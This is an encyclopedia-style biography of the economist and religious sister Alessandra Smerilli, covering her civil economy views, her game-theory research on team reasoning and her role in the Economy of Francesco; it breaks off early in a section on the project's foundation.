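# Sister Alessandra Smerilli: Salesian economist and Vatican official

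## Her training, her teaching and the civil economy school

Alessandra Smerilli (born 14 November 1974) is an Italian economist and Catholic religious sister who heads the Vatican's Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development. Pope Leo XIV named her to the post on 30 June 2026, with effect from 1 September (Holy See Press Office, *Resignations and Appointments, 30.06.2026*, 2026). Before she moved to the Vatican, she was an academic economist in Rome and studied why people cooperate when each of them would be better off not cooperating.

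A dicastery is a department, similar to a ministry, of the Roman Curia, the central administration through which the pope governs the Catholic Church. The prefect leads the dicastery, the secretary ranks second and manages its daily work, and undersecretaries rank third. Smerilli has held all three positions. Cardinal Michael Czerny, her predecessor as prefect, compared the secretary's job to that of a chief executive in *Sister Alessandra Smerilli is the new Prefect of the Dicastery* (2026), from the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development.

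The dicastery's name comes from Catholic social teaching, which covers work, property, poverty and the common good. Popes have added to it since Leo XIII wrote about the condition of workers in 1891. It holds that God intends the goods of the earth for everyone, which limits what owners may do with their property. It also holds that states and other large bodies should support families and local communities without absorbing them, a principle called subsidiarity. In this teaching, integral human development means development that serves the whole person and every person, so a rise in national income alone does not qualify.

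Smerilli belongs to the Daughters of Mary Help of Christians, better known as the Salesian Sisters. John Bosco, a priest in Turin who ran schools and workshops for poor boys, founded the order with Maria Domenica Mazzarello in 1872 to do similar work among girls. Education is still its main work, which explains much about how Smerilli came to economics.

### From Vasto to Norwich

Smerilli comes from Vasto, on the Adriatic coast of Abruzzo, where she finished at the scientific high school in July 1993. She began her formation as a sister the same year. She hoped to study psychology and work with poor young people, perhaps in a shelter. She told Aggiornamenti Sociali (2018), the journal of the Jesuits in Milan, that economics was the one page of the university brochures she always skipped. Her superior asked her to study it anyway, and Smerilli remembered feeling as if she were in a bad dream.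 The superior argued that the order always needed a sister with that training, and that economics was going to govern the world and its politics, so educators could not ignore it.

Catholic-Hierarchy's *Sister Alessandra Smerilli, F.M.A* (2024) lists 1997 as the year she entered the order. The two dates are compatible, since formation lasts several years and 1997 probably marks a later step such as first vows.

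Accounts of where she studied also differ, because some leave out a degree. The short biography in the Holy See Press Office's *Resignations and Appointments, 24.03.2021* (2021) covers only her doctorates and so omits Roma Tre University, while other accounts mention Roma Tre but omit La Sapienza. The University of Chieti-Pescara's *CV Suor Alessandra Smerilli* (2024) lists all three degrees: a first degree in economics, with honours, from Roma Tre in July 2001; a doctorate in political economy from La Sapienza in June 2006; and a second doctorate, in economics, from the University of East Anglia in Norwich in 2014.

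Economics put her off at first because of its reasoning about maximisation and its axiom of non-satiation, under which a consumer prefers one basket of goods to another if it contains at least as much of everything and more of something. She pointed out to Aggiornamenti Sociali that Gandhi thought a person could live well with less. But she decided that moral criticism from outside would change nothing, because it leaves the foundations of the theory alone, and that economists would have to repair the theory from within. Some of her teachers showed her what they thought a repaired version might look like, and she went on to doctoral work on "we-rationality", the idea that a person can rationally choose as a member of a group.

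Her main supervisor at Norwich was Robert Sugden, who had helped develop the formal theory of such choices, and her second was Shaun Hargreaves Heap. In the acknowledgements of her thesis, *New Perspectives on Cooperation and Team Reasoning* (2014), she also thanks Luigino Bruni and Stefano Zamagni, the two economists who had revived the Italian tradition of civil economy. She wrote one chapter of the thesis with Bruni.

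### Auxilium and the first Church appointments

Smerilli's academic home was the Pontifical Faculty of Educational Sciences "Auxilium" in Rome, which her order runs. It began in 1954 as an institute of pedagogy and religious studies, and in 1970 it became the first pontifical faculty run by a women's religious institute, according to *Italy*, a notice from the Salesian news agency ANS. Jose and Ruffinatto trace its approach to Bosco's ideas about education in *Pontifical Faculty of Educational Sciences "Auxilium"*.

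She taught political economy and elements of statistics there, mostly to students who were not going to be economists. It is uncertain when she started, but she was already attached to the faculty during her Norwich years, since she thanks it in her thesis for letting her study abroad. By March 2021 she was full professor of political economy, according to ANS's *Vatican* (2021). Her writing for the faculty could be practical. *Privacy E Comportamenti Economici* (Smerilli, 2018), on the economics of privacy, introduced talks from a round table held at Auxilium the previous autumn. From 2016 she was also a visiting professor at the University of Pennsylvania's Behavioral Ethics Lab.

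The Church was using her as an adviser well before she had a Vatican office. From 2008 she sat on the committee of the Social Weeks of Italian Catholics, a national congress on social questions that is linked to the Italian bishops, and in early 2018 she was the committee's only woman. In October 2018 she was an auditor at the Synod of Bishops, the assembly that advises the pope. Pope Francis made her a councillor of Vatican City State in April 2019, and she became a consultor of the synod's general secretariat that May.

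She also sat on the ethics committees of the fund manager Etica SGR, the cooperative consortium Charis and a microcredit lender.

### What civil economists believe

Civil economy is an Italian school of economics that treats markets as places of reciprocity and mutual help as well as exchange. Smerilli co-founded its teaching arm, the School of Civil Economy, and has taught there.

Adherents of the civil economy school look back to Antonio Genovesi (1713–1769), a priest and philosopher who in 1754 took up one of Europe's first chairs of economics, in Naples. He published his lectures in the 1760s as *Lezioni di commercio o sia di economia civile*, about a decade before Adam Smith's *The Wealth of Nations*. Both men thought commerce could make a nation prosper. In Smith's best-known passage, the butcher, the brewer and the baker supply our dinner out of regard for their own interest, while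 Genovesi described trade as mutual assistance among people who need one another. Genovesi also emphasized what he called public faith, the trust among fellow citizens without which few people will lend, invest or sign a contract with a stranger. He blamed much of the poverty of the Kingdom of Naples on the lack of it.

The civil economy tradition faded as British political economy became the model for economics. Bruni and Zamagni revived it, above all in their book *Economia civile* (2004).

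Reciprocity lies between a contract and a gift. Under a contract, each side owes the other something of agreed value, and a court can enforce the debt. In a reciprocal relation, one person gives first without that guarantee. She hopes for a response but accepts that it may be worth less than what she gave, arrive much later, or go to a third person. Civil economists call an act gratuitous (the Italian noun is *gratuità*) when someone does it because it is worth doing, whatever she also receives for it. A nurse on full salary can therefore act gratuitously, while a company that hands out free samples does not. Pope Benedict XVI took up the idea in his encyclical *Caritas in Veritate* (2009), where he argued that gratuitousness belongs inside normal economic activity and should not have to wait until profits have been made.

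Hiring best shows how civil economy differs from standard economics. Suppose a firm has made a good profit, and a man in the same town has been out of work for years. In the standard account, the firm hires him if his work will bring in at least his wage. Otherwise, the owners keep the profit and the state taxes part of it to pay him a benefit. The firm is responsible for efficiency and the state for fairness. In an interview with Santos (2018) for a Brazilian Jesuit institute, Smerilli gave the Economy of Communion as a counterexample. Chiara Lubich, founder of the Catholic Focolare movement, started this network of businesses in Brazil in 1991. The firms divide their profit into three parts. One goes back into the business, another funds the formation of a new economy, and the third goes to the poor, chiefly by creating jobs for people whom other employers have left out. In such a firm,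 the man in the example would have a wage and colleagues, and would contribute something in return.

Smerilli said that the system works, but she gave no figures, and it is hard to judge from her description how many firms could do the same against competitors who keep all their profit. She drew policy conclusions from it. Asked about a universal basic income, she replied that work is more than a way to earn a living, and that a society with the money to pay everyone an income might better spend it on creating work. She proposed cutting the working day from eight hours to six so that firms could employ more people, with the other two hours given to caring for children and the old. She opposed a tax on robots, arguing that employment had tended to grow where new technology arrived freely, but she wanted firms to spend part of their productivity gains on retraining.

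Smerilli does not oppose markets. When Pope Francis began to say that "this economy kills", she was among the economists who objected, because she thought his remarks had no scientific basis. She later came to believe that existing economic categories were inadequate for the changes under way, and that it was economists' job to give the pope's intuitions a scientific basis. She still insisted that somebody has to create wealth before anyone can redistribute it.

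Her account of traditional economic theory is less careful. She told Santos that in Smith's theory everything goes well if each person pursues his own interest, and that this breaks down for shared resources such as land and water. Everyone would be better off if people thought of themselves and of others at the same time, she said, and traditional theory cannot account for that possibility. Smith's view was more complicated, and economists have for generations taught the overuse of shared resources as a standard case in which everyone would gain if each person held back. Civil economists do have a distinctive point about the remedy. The usual proposals are private ownership, a tax or a regulator. Elinor Ostrom, the first woman to win the Nobel prize in economics and a scholar Smerilli often holds up as a model, documented communities that looked after pastures and fisheries for centuries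 under their own rules.

### The books for general readers

Smerilli wrote much of her popular work with Bruni. *Benedetta economia* (2008) is about Benedict of Norcia and Francis of Assisi in European economic history. Both saints renounced property, but their followers influenced economic life. Benedictine monasteries were large, well-organised estates whose rule gave manual work a dignity it had lacked in the ancient world, and in the fifteenth century Franciscan friars set up the *monti di pietà*, which lent small sums to the poor against a pledge at low rates. The book's title plays on *benedetta*, which means "blessed" and echoes Benedetto, the Italian form of Benedict's name. *La leggerezza del ferro* (2010) introduces the economics of values-based organisations, such as charities and religious orders, which people join partly for their ideals. *L'altra metà dell'economia* ("The other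 half of the economy") is about gratuitousness and its place in markets. On her own she wrote *Carismi, economia, profezia* (2017), on how religious orders should manage their works and money, and a collection of short pieces on civil economy.

*Donna economia* ("Woman economy", 2020) has the most contentious thesis of Smerilli's books. Dario Quarta, reviewing it for L'Osservatore Romano in *A beautiful and possible economy* (2020), describes it as a challenge addressed first of all to women. Smerilli argues that women have their own way of looking at reality and living relationships, and that they should bring it into business and finance. She asks them not to imitate men, though that is still the easier route to the top. Her aim is for men and women to look at the world together. She connects this with the civil economists' usual concerns: cooperation in place of competition, better measures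 of well-being than income, and relational goods, such as friendship, which exist only between people.

Her evidence, which she had given to Aggiornamenti Sociali two years earlier, came partly from experiments. In these, women on average took fewer risks than men, competed less, responded less to outside incentives and were better at resolving dilemmas in groups. She concluded that firms which manage staff through bonuses and contests are using tools made for men. She also said that companies with many women on their boards are more innovative and survive crises better, though that may partly be because secure, well-run companies appoint more women. She told Santos that women's response to incentives is cultural, because women in matriarchal societies behave very differently. If so, a "female" style of economics describes what women have learned from a particular history, above all from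 doing most of the caring, and men could learn it too. She seems to accept this, since she wants women to teach men the work of care.

### The objection from social preferences

Many economists would say that civil economy attacks a position their discipline gave up long ago. Nothing in the standard theory of choice requires people to be selfish. Gandhi's liking for a simple life can go into his preferences like anything else, and so can concern for others. Smerilli herself lists the main models of this kind in her thesis, built on altruism, on reciprocity or on a dislike of inequality. Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt's model of 1999 is the best known of the last sort. For two people, where *x* is my income and *y* is yours, it gives my satisfaction as

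*U* = *x* − α · max(*y* − *x*, 0) − β · max(*x* − *y*, 0)

Here α measures how much a person minds having less than another, and β how much they mind having more. Suppose an owner has a profit of 100 and her neighbour has nothing. Her satisfaction is 100 − 100β if she keeps it all and 50 if she gives half away, so she will share whenever β is greater than one half. The model can therefore describe an Economy of Communion entrepreneur as an owner with a high β, without a new idea of rationality.

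Gold and Sugden, one of whom supervised Smerilli's thesis while the other examined it, give the sharpest answer in *Theories of Team Agency*, though they were writing about the theory of group choice and not defending civil economy. They observe that a person with altruistic preferences, or an aversion to inequality, is still choosing what she herself most prefers. The β in the formula describes only the owner's own preferences, and her neighbour appears only as a number that pleases or bothers her. Civil economists, by contrast, use "reciprocity" to mean a relation in which each side sees the other as a partner in a common undertaking. Smerilli made the same complaint when she told Santos that economics needs a more relational subject at its base.

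The two descriptions of the owner really do differ, and the difference probably matters to the man she hires. But it doesn't yet give an economist a reason to change models, because an owner with a high β and an owner who thinks in terms of "we" may well hire the same man at the same wage. A reason to change would require finding situations in which the two ways of thinking lead to different choices, and then seeing what people do. Smerilli's academic research on team reasoning, in which people choose by asking "what should we do?", was in large part an attempt to do this.

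## Her research on why people cooperate

Game theorists study choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Two of their simplest games show how asking "what should I do?" differs from asking "what should we do?" In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect, without being able to talk to each other. The payoffs here are illustrative, with the row player's listed first.

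| | She cooperates | She defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3, 3 | −4, 4 |
| You defect | 4, −4 | 1, 1 |

You get more by defecting, whatever the other player does. If she cooperates, you get 4 instead of 3, and if she defects, you get 1 instead of −4. The same is true for her, so standard theory predicts that both players defect and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Smerilli notes in her thesis that real people cooperate much more often than the theory predicts.

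The other game, Hi-Lo, looks too easy to be worth studying.

| | She picks High | She picks Low |
|---|---|---|
| You pick High | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| You pick Low | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Almost everyone picks High, but standard theory cannot explain why. You should pick High if you expect the other player to pick High, and Low if you expect her to pick Low. Both matching pairs are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither player can gain by changing only her own choice. The other player has a reason to pick High only if she expects you to, so you can't take it for granted that she will.

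Michael Bacharach, an Oxford economist, and Robert Sugden, Smerilli's supervisor, both proposed team reasoning as an answer. A player who reasons this way works out which combination of actions would be best for the group and then does her part in it. She therefore chooses High in Hi-Lo and cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Bacharach and Sugden disagreed about when people team-reason. Bacharach thought it depends on the player's frame, the set of concepts with which she sees the decision. She doesn't choose her frame, but if the "we" frame comes to mind, she identifies with the group and automatically starts to team-reason. Sugden thought that a person could identify with a group and still not team-reason, unless the members had common reason to believe that the others were doing so too.

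Bacharach did allow for unreliable partners. Suppose each player in the Prisoner's Dilemma above team-reasons with probability *w* and otherwise defects, and let the team's utility be the average of the two payoffs. That average is 3 if both cooperate, 0 if only one does and 1 if neither does. If team reasoners cooperate, the team can expect

3*w*² + 0 · 2*w*(1 − *w*) + 1 · (1 − *w*)² = 4*w*² − 2*w* + 1

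If team reasoners also defect, everybody defects and the team gets 1, so cooperation is better for the team only when *w* is greater than 1/2.

The same example illustrates how Bacharach and Sugden differ. At *w* = 0.6, cooperation gives the team 1.24 on average. But a team-reasoning player expects only 0.2 for herself, from a 60 per cent chance of 3 and a 40 per cent chance of −4, which is less than the 1 she would get if everyone defected. Bacharach's team reasoner cooperates anyway, because she is asking what is best for the team. Under Sugden's condition she could reasonably refuse, since she has no assurance that the other player is team-reasoning too.

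### Moving between "I" and "we"

Bacharach died before he could explain where *w* comes from. He treated it as given and admitted that this was a gap in his theory. In *We-thinking and vacillation between frames*, Smerilli (2010) went through his published and unpublished papers to see how he might have filled the gap. *Theory and Decision* published her paper in 2012.

Bacharach's most promising idea was that people start to think as "we" when they notice that they depend on each other. Two players in a Prisoner's Dilemma can see that mutual defection is bad for both and that neither can escape it alone, which may lead them to see the problem as shared. This explains how someone moves from "I" to "we", but not how she might move back, even though Bacharach saw that a player about to cooperate may suddenly think the other could double-cross her.

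Smerilli points out that Bacharach's theory did not allow for a player who fears a double-cross. To have that fear, a player has to use the "we" frame to see why she is expected to cooperate, and the "I" frame to see why the other player might take advantage of it. Bacharach's players could use only one frame at a time, and anyone who saw the "we" frame was already committed to it.

Smerilli's remedy was to separate seeing a frame from endorsing it. She kept Bacharach's comparison of the two frames with Rubin's vase, a drawing that people see as a vase or as two faces but never as both at once. In her account, psychology decides which frame a player starts in. The player finds the solution within that frame, then tests it from the other one. A player who started with "I" asks whether both players would do better by moving together to another outcome. A player who started with "we" asks whether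 she would do better by changing her own choice alone. If the answer is yes, the player tends to switch frames.

High passes both tests in Hi-Lo, and Smerilli calls such an outcome an I-we equilibrium. Low passes only the individual test, so a player who arrives at Low will tend to move to the "we" frame, find High and stay there. Thinking as "I" can also help a team choose between outcomes. In one of her games, two outcomes give each player 2 and are equally good for the team, but in one of them either player could get 3 by switching alone, so only the other is stable.

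No outcome in the Prisoner's Dilemma passes both tests. Mutual defection fails for the team and mutual cooperation fails for each individual, so the player keeps going back and forth. Smerilli models this as a Markov chain, a process in which the chance of each move depends only on the current state. The chance of leaving "I" rises with *G*, the team's gain from moving to its own solution. The chance of leaving "we" rises with *T*, a measure of what the players could gain by deserting that solution one at a time. In the long run, the probability of thinking as "we" is

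*G* / (*G* + *T*)

In the illustration, the team gains 2 by moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation, and each player could then gain 1 by defecting alone. The sum of these two temptations, *T*, is 2, so the probability is 2/(2 + 2), or one half. If the payoff for a lone defector rose from 4 to 8, *T* would be 10 and the probability would fall to 2/(2 + 10), or one sixth.

So the model uses the payoffs to derive a number that Bacharach had to assume. It also distinguishes games that an earlier measure could not tell apart. Jonathan Tan and Daniel Zizzo had proposed that people team-reason more when their interests are in harmony, which they measured by the correlation between the players' payoffs. Smerilli gives two games with the same correlation, −0.8. In one, reasoning as "I" and reasoning as "we" lead to the same outcome, while the other is a Prisoner's Dilemma.

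The exact probabilities deserve less trust. Smerilli requires only that *T* rise with the temptations and leaves open how to combine them. For a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3 each for cooperation, 2 each for defection, and 4 and 1 when only one player defects, her 2010 version gives each frame a probability of one half. That result comes from averaging the two temptations. Adding them, as she does in another example, would give "we" a probability of one third. She suggests that constant switching could explain why people cooperate about half the time in experiments. It could, but the matching figure is weak evidence for the model. She also left out unreliable partners for simplicity, but they matter in the illustration, where her formula gives exactly the probability at which, on Bacharach's calculation, the team gains nothing by cooperating.

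### The experiments with Faillo and Sugden

Hi-Lo cannot show whether people team-reason, because level-k reasoning predicts the same choice. In level-k theory, a level-0 player picks at random, a level-1 player makes the best reply to level 0, a level-2 player makes the best reply to level 1, and so on. Against a random player, High is worth 1 on average and Low a half, so level-1 players pick High. Players at each higher level then pick High as the best reply to the level below, without thinking in terms of "we".

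Smerilli therefore needed games in which the theories make different predictions. She began with a pilot, run with Sugden and Marco Faillo, an economist at the University of Trento. *The roles of level-k and team reasoning in solving coordination games* (Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden, 2013) reports the pilot, which is also in her thesis. The theories made opposite predictions in six of its 11 games. The three economists then ran a larger experiment, which they circulated in 2016 as *Can a single theory explain coordination?* and published in 2017 as *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games*.

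For the larger experiment they recruited 126 undergraduates in Trento, who each played 18 games with anonymous partners and learned no results until the end. In each game the student saw three circles, each showing an amount in euros for "you" and an amount for "the other". If both players clicked on the same circle, they got the amounts it showed; otherwise both got nothing. At the end the experimenters paid out one randomly chosen game.

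Two of the circles always formed a pair, either identical or mirror images of each other, and the third was the odd one out. If the paired circles are worth 10 to each player and the odd one is worth 9, a level-1 player goes for a 10. But the players have no good way to agree on which 10, so if both go for one, they match only half the time and earn 5 on average. A team reasoner sees this and picks the 9. The experimenters chose the payoffs so that team reasoning favoured the odd circle in all 18 games, while level-k reasoning favoured one of the pair in nine of them.

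The table gives eight of the games. "Level-k players" means those at level 1 and above.

| Paired circles | Odd circle | Level-k players predicted to choose the odd circle | Students who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 9 and 9, 10 | 8, 7 | none | 1.6% |
| 10, 9 and 9, 10 | 9, 8 | none | 5.6% |
| 10, 10 and 10, 10 | 9, 9 | none | 13.5% |
| 11, 10 and 10, 11 | 12, 9 | half | 19.8% |
| 10, 9 and 9, 10 | 8, 8 | none | 43.7% |
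| 10, 9 and 9, 10 | 9, 9 | none | 69.0% |
| 11, 9 and 9, 11 | 10, 10 | none | 88.9% |
| 10, 9 and 9, 10 | 10, 10 | at least half | 97.6% |

Neither theory did well overall, even on an easy test. Faillo and colleagues checked only whether each theory correctly predicted if more or fewer than a third of the students, the share expected from random clicking, would choose the odd circle. Team reasoning was right in 11 of the 18 games and level-k reasoning in 12. Both were wrong in two games, including the one with 12 and 9 in the odd circle.

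Team reasoning failed in the seven games where the odd circle was no more equal than the paired ones and did not offer both players at least as much. Level-k reasoning failed in four games where it predicted that players would avoid an odd circle with a more equal split, and in two where it predicted that half of them would choose an odd circle with a less equal one. When the paired circles offered 10 and 9 euros, adding one euro to the odd circle, from 9 and 8 to 9 and 9, raised the share of players who chose it from 5.6 to 69 per cent.

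This result bears on the objection that social preferences can explain everything that thinking as "we" is meant to explain, because here thinking about the pair and caring about inequality lead to different choices. A level-1 player in Fehr and Schmidt's model would choose 9 and 9 over 10 for herself and 9 for the other only if β, her dislike of having more, were at least 1. She would then be willing to throw away a euro of her own just to stop being ahead, which Fehr and Schmidt thought very implausible. It is much more likely that the students who chose the equal circle were looking for an outcome on which both players could settle.

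The players may not have been team-reasoning in Bacharach's exact sense, because the experimenters observed only their choices and had to infer the reasoning. The experimenters also considered a rival explanation, in which everyone team-reasons but some people fail to notice that they cannot agree on one of the paired circles. They concede that this would fit the main patterns in their data, but they reject it because of earlier experiments with students in Chicago. Those students coordinated well on the label "Sears Tower" when the payoffs were equal, but did no better than chance once the players' interests differed slightly. Anyone who could use a famous landmark to coordinate in the equal game should also have been able to use it in the unequal one.

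They conclude that people use both kinds of reasoning and that the game affects which one they use. The same students must often have used both, since almost none chose the odd circle in one game and almost nine in ten chose it in another. This fits Smerilli's view that people move between frames. Her formula doesn't predict the pattern, though, because it compares outcomes as if the players could agree on any of them. On her account, these games should also have favoured team reasoning, since no player acting alone could gain by abandoning the team's solution, but team reasoning failed in seven of them.

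### Is team reasoning too general?

Critics can object that team reasoning explains too much, because for any Pareto-optimal outcome, meaning one where nobody can gain without somebody else losing, there is a team utility function that ranks it best. Bacharach required only that the team never prefer an outcome that is worse for some members and better for none, and he allowed weighted sums of the members' payoffs. If one player in the illustrated Prisoner's Dilemma has nine times the weight of the other, mutual cooperation scores 9 × 3 + 3 = 30. The team would then prefer that the favoured player exploit the other by defecting while the other cooperates, which scores 9 × 4 − 4 = 32.

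Istrate (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents*, gives a related reason to think the theory is loose. He compares it with Kantian equilibrium, in which each player picks the action that would be best if everyone picked it. He finds that every Kantian equilibrium is also a team-reasoning equilibrium, but some team-reasoning equilibria are not Kantian.

Defenders can answer by restricting the team's utility before they look at the data. Faillo and colleagues assumed that it treats the players alike, rises with each player's payoff and never favours inequality or risk for its own sake. Equal treatment is hard to avoid among anonymous strangers, because they have no grounds for favouring either player. These assumptions rule out the exploiting team, because payoffs of 4 and −4 cannot be better than 0 each, which is worse than 3 each. The assumptions were also enough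 to give a definite prediction in all 18 games. The theory was wrong in seven of them, so it is not compatible with every possible result.

The answer is weaker outside the laboratory. Parents may give a child's interests extra weight, and the members of a firm have different jobs and different claims on its profit. To predict what such a group will do, an economist needs independent evidence about its aims. Theories of social preferences have a similar problem, because they can also explain almost anything if the economist can choose α and β after seeing how people behave.

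### Why the most committed may leave first

In a thesis chapter, Smerilli and Luigino Bruni model cooperation among people who play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly, with successful strategies spreading over time. Some players always defect and some always cooperate. "Brave" players begin by cooperating and stop for good if the other player defects, while "cautious" ones begin by defecting and cooperate only with someone who has cooperated from the start.

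Smerilli and Bruni found that unconditional cooperators, whom game theorists often call suckers, can be essential, because only they get cautious players to cooperate. A brave player stops cooperating after a cautious player's first defection, just before the latter would have started to cooperate. But if there are too many unconditional cooperators, defectors exploit them and multiply. Cooperation therefore does best in a mixed population.

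Charities and religious orders also depend on a minority who give more than they have to. Bruni and Smerilli wrote about such organisations in "The value of vocation", a 2009 article in the *Review of Social Economy*, and later in a book, *Economics of values-based organizations*. A values-based organisation has to grow and change without losing its identity. The danger is that its ideals decline and the people who care most about them leave first.

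They started from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Hirschman argued that people who are unhappy with an organisation can leave ("exit") or complain and try to change it ("voice"). The two can work against each other, because those who care most about quality would make the best critics but may also be the quickest to leave. In a charity, someone who came mainly for a convenient job may hardly notice that the mission has weakened, but a colleague who came for the mission has lost her reason for being there. She will probably protest first, and if the managers ignore her, she leaves.

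Bruni and Smerilli combined this with models of critical mass, in which each person's decision depends on what others have done. Committed members supply much of the quality they care about, so each departure lowers it for those who remain. Suppose an organisation has five members and its ideal quality is 100. The members leave when quality falls below 90, 80, 70, 60 and 50 respectively, and each exit lowers quality by another 12 points. Nobody leaves if a bad decision lowers quality to 91, but if it lowers quality to 88, the most committed member leaves and quality drops to 76. That is too low for the second member, whose exit lowers it to 64, and the exits continue until all five members have left and quality is 28.

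A difference of three points in the original decision determined whether the organisation survived. Its managers might see the first departure as the loss of one difficult colleague, particularly as the other four were still content at 88. Listening to her would have saved all five. Making the organisation less dependent on any one person would have saved the other four, because the chain would stop after the first exit if each exit took away 8 points or fewer.

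Who leaves first depends on how hard it is for each person to leave. Hirschman's third term, loyalty, is an attachment that makes people stay and argue longer than they otherwise would, and it is often strongest in the most committed members. A sister who has taken vows cannot leave her order as easily as an employee changes jobs, and she may keep protesting long after less committed colleagues have found work elsewhere.

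## The Economy of Francesco and the Vatican COVID-19 Commission

Smerilli became known outside Italy through her senior positions in two projects that Pope Francis started. The Economy of Francesco, launched in May 2019, is a network of young people looking for a fairer economy. The Vatican COVID-19 Commission, launched in March 2020, worked on what should follow the pandemic.

### From the pope's letter to the Assisi pact

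The Economy of Francesco grew out of conversations in about 2018 between Pope Francis and Luigino Bruni, Smerilli's frequent co-author. Domenico Sorrentino, the bishop of Assisi, joined them once they had settled on his city. Sorrentino gave this account at a briefing before the 2022 meeting, and the Holy See Press Office published the briefing as *Press Conference to present the event “Economy of Francesco”* (2022). The name refers to both Saint Francis of Assisi and the pope who took his name.

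In *Message of the Holy Father Francis for the event “Economy of Francesco”*, dated 1 May 2019, Francis (2019) invited young economists and entrepreneurs to Assisi in March 2020 to make a "covenant" with him "to give a soul to the economy of tomorrow". The invitation was open to non-Catholics and non-believers. Francis criticised models of growth that fail the environment, the family, workers and future generations, but left the young people to work out what should replace them.

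More than 3,000 people from over 120 countries responded, according to The Economy of Francesco's *Mission, Vision, Values and Culture* (2026). The organisers planned a two-day preparatory meeting for 500 of them, then a three-day event for up to 2,000. When the pandemic made travel impossible, the two-day preparation became nine months of online work.

Most of that work took place in twelve thematic groups, which the organisers call villages. Their names usually pair an economic term with one that seems to conflict with it, such as "finance and humanity", "work and care" or "business and peace". Smerilli described how the villages worked at an October 2020 briefing, which appears in the Holy See Press Office's *Conferenza Stampa su “Economy of Francesco”* (2020). The scientific committee chose one junior and one senior coordinator for each village, and about ten experienced people helped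 them. The older members commented on the young people's proposals and helped them fit their ideals to what was feasible. By the time of the briefing, the network had also held about 300 preparatory events and 27 online seminars.

About 2,000 people from 115 countries enrolled in the online event of 19 to 21 November 2020, and nearly 1,000 young people had been active in the villages. In *Economy of Francesco*, Watkins (2020) reported more than 48,000 YouTube views for the first day, a number that surprised the organisers.

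The meeting in Assisi finally took place from 22 to 24 September 2022, with about 1,000 participants, half the number first planned. Almost half came from Europe, 31 per cent from Latin America, 10 per cent from Africa, 8 per cent from Asia and 3 per cent from North America and Oceania. Thirty per cent worked in research, 30 per cent came from business, and 40 per cent were "changemakers", the organisers' word for people who run social or environmental projects.

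On the last day, Francis signed a pact with the participants. Lilly Ralyn Satidtanasarn, a 14-year-old from Thailand, signed for all of them, according to the United World Project's *Pope Francis signs the “pact” with the youth*. The text, which L'Osservatore Romano published as *Assisi Pact 2022* (2022), contains no targets or deadlines. In it, the young people promise to spend their lives building "an economy of the Gospel", one that opposes the spread of arms, looks after the natural world and serves the human person.

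### What Smerilli did

Smerilli sat on the scientific committee, which Bruni directed. Sorrentino chaired the organising committee, which included the diocese, the Economy of Communion and the Serafico Institute, a centre for disabled children in Assisi. Global Sisters Report's *Pope names Salesian sister undersecretary at dicastery* describes her as "one of the driving forces" of the project. No one at either briefing credited her with running a particular village.

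Smerilli also contributed from inside the Vatican. The development dicastery had supported the project from early on, and Sorrentino said at a 2022 briefing that its help had become more effective over the years, thanks in particular to Smerilli, by then its secretary. She told the same briefing that the Church had a duty to follow what the young people were doing and should resist the temptation to enclose them and their projects "in pre-existing structures".

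Her ideas were in circulation. One village's Italian name, "economia è donna" ("the economy is a woman"), was close to the title of her 2020 book. In October 2020 she said that many of the villages shared the theme of giving care more value in society and the economy, along with the need for a more feminine outlook and more participation by women to make the economy and finance more inclusive.

### Results, critics and replies

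The project has produced a fair amount of writing and several small ventures. By 2022 an academy of about twenty young scholars was doing research, and participants had compiled a glossary of 33 economic concepts. One edition of its school proposed a "plant paradigm", in which firms and institutions would become more like plants, with less hierarchy and more distributed power. Nine participants from eight countries set up The Farm of Francis, which had pilot projects in Nigeria and Brazil. Others equipped two schools in Zambia to teach computing. The organisers described this work at the 2022 briefing but gave no figures for harvests, jobs or incomes, so it is hard to tell how well the ventures worked.

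The first criticism appeared in the Italian Catholic daily La Nuova Bussola Quotidiana ten months before the planned meeting. In *Quando i francescani scoprirono il capitalismo* ("When the Franciscans discovered capitalism"), Piombini (2019) feared that the organisers would present the medieval Christian economy as a cult of poverty and set it against the free market. In *Con S. Francesco, contro la decrescita “misericordiosa”* (2019), the banker Ettore Gotti Tedeschi, a former president of the Vatican bank, wrote that he expected utopias wrongly drawn from Saint Francis.

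The organisers accepted more of the history than these critics expected. Sorrentino denied that Saint Francis rejected the economy when he gave up his possessions, and called the gesture a kind of "refounding" of it. Enzo Fortunato, a Franciscan who ran the project's press office, credited the friars with the *monti di pietà* and even double-entry bookkeeping. The bookkeeping claim goes too far, since Italian merchants had used the method for more than a century before the friar Luca Pacioli printed a description in 1494. The participants did not reject markets either. A Catholic News Service report in *America* (2020) found that they were not calling for an end to capitalism.

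The choice of advisers deserves more criticism. Before the first meeting, the Catholic writer Thomas Storck noted in *Can We Return To a Truly Catholic Economics* that many of the invited economists were known for views outside the mainstream. The guests in 2022 included Kate Raworth, Vandana Shiva and Jeffrey Sachs, all critics of conventional growth. Young economists with bad ideas would have learned more from people who disagreed with them.

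After the 2020 event, Cascioli (2020) complained in *There's no room for Christ in the "Assisi Accord"* that its solutions were already in wide circulation and that it had left out Christ. Return to Order's *The 'Economy of Francesco' Repackages Radical Themes in Assisi*, from an American traditionalist group, made a similar complaint about unoriginality after the pact. The religious objection is easier to answer, at least on paper, because the signatories of the pact promised an economy of the Gospel, and the organisers' 2026 statement roots the network's values in the person of Jesus while keeping the network open to other beliefs.

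The organisers mostly ask for more time to produce original ideas. Sorrentino said that mature results would probably come later. Annett and Sachs, who advised the effort, defended it in *Why the 'Economy of Francesco' can develop a new economics*. The philosopher and economist Paolo Santori has been more specific about what is missing. In *The Economics of Francesco between the already and the not yet*, he distinguishes economic practice from economic knowledge and argues that the practice needed a science to match. Patience is reasonable with students in their twenties, but a network that set out to change economics eventually needs results that economists outside it can check.

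### The foundation and the fraternity index

In a 2023 consultation, members of the network asked for a structure of their own, and the organisers established the Economy of Francesco Foundation on 23 September 2024. Francis received a delegation two days later, as Catholic News Agency reported in *Pope Francis to young economists* (2024).

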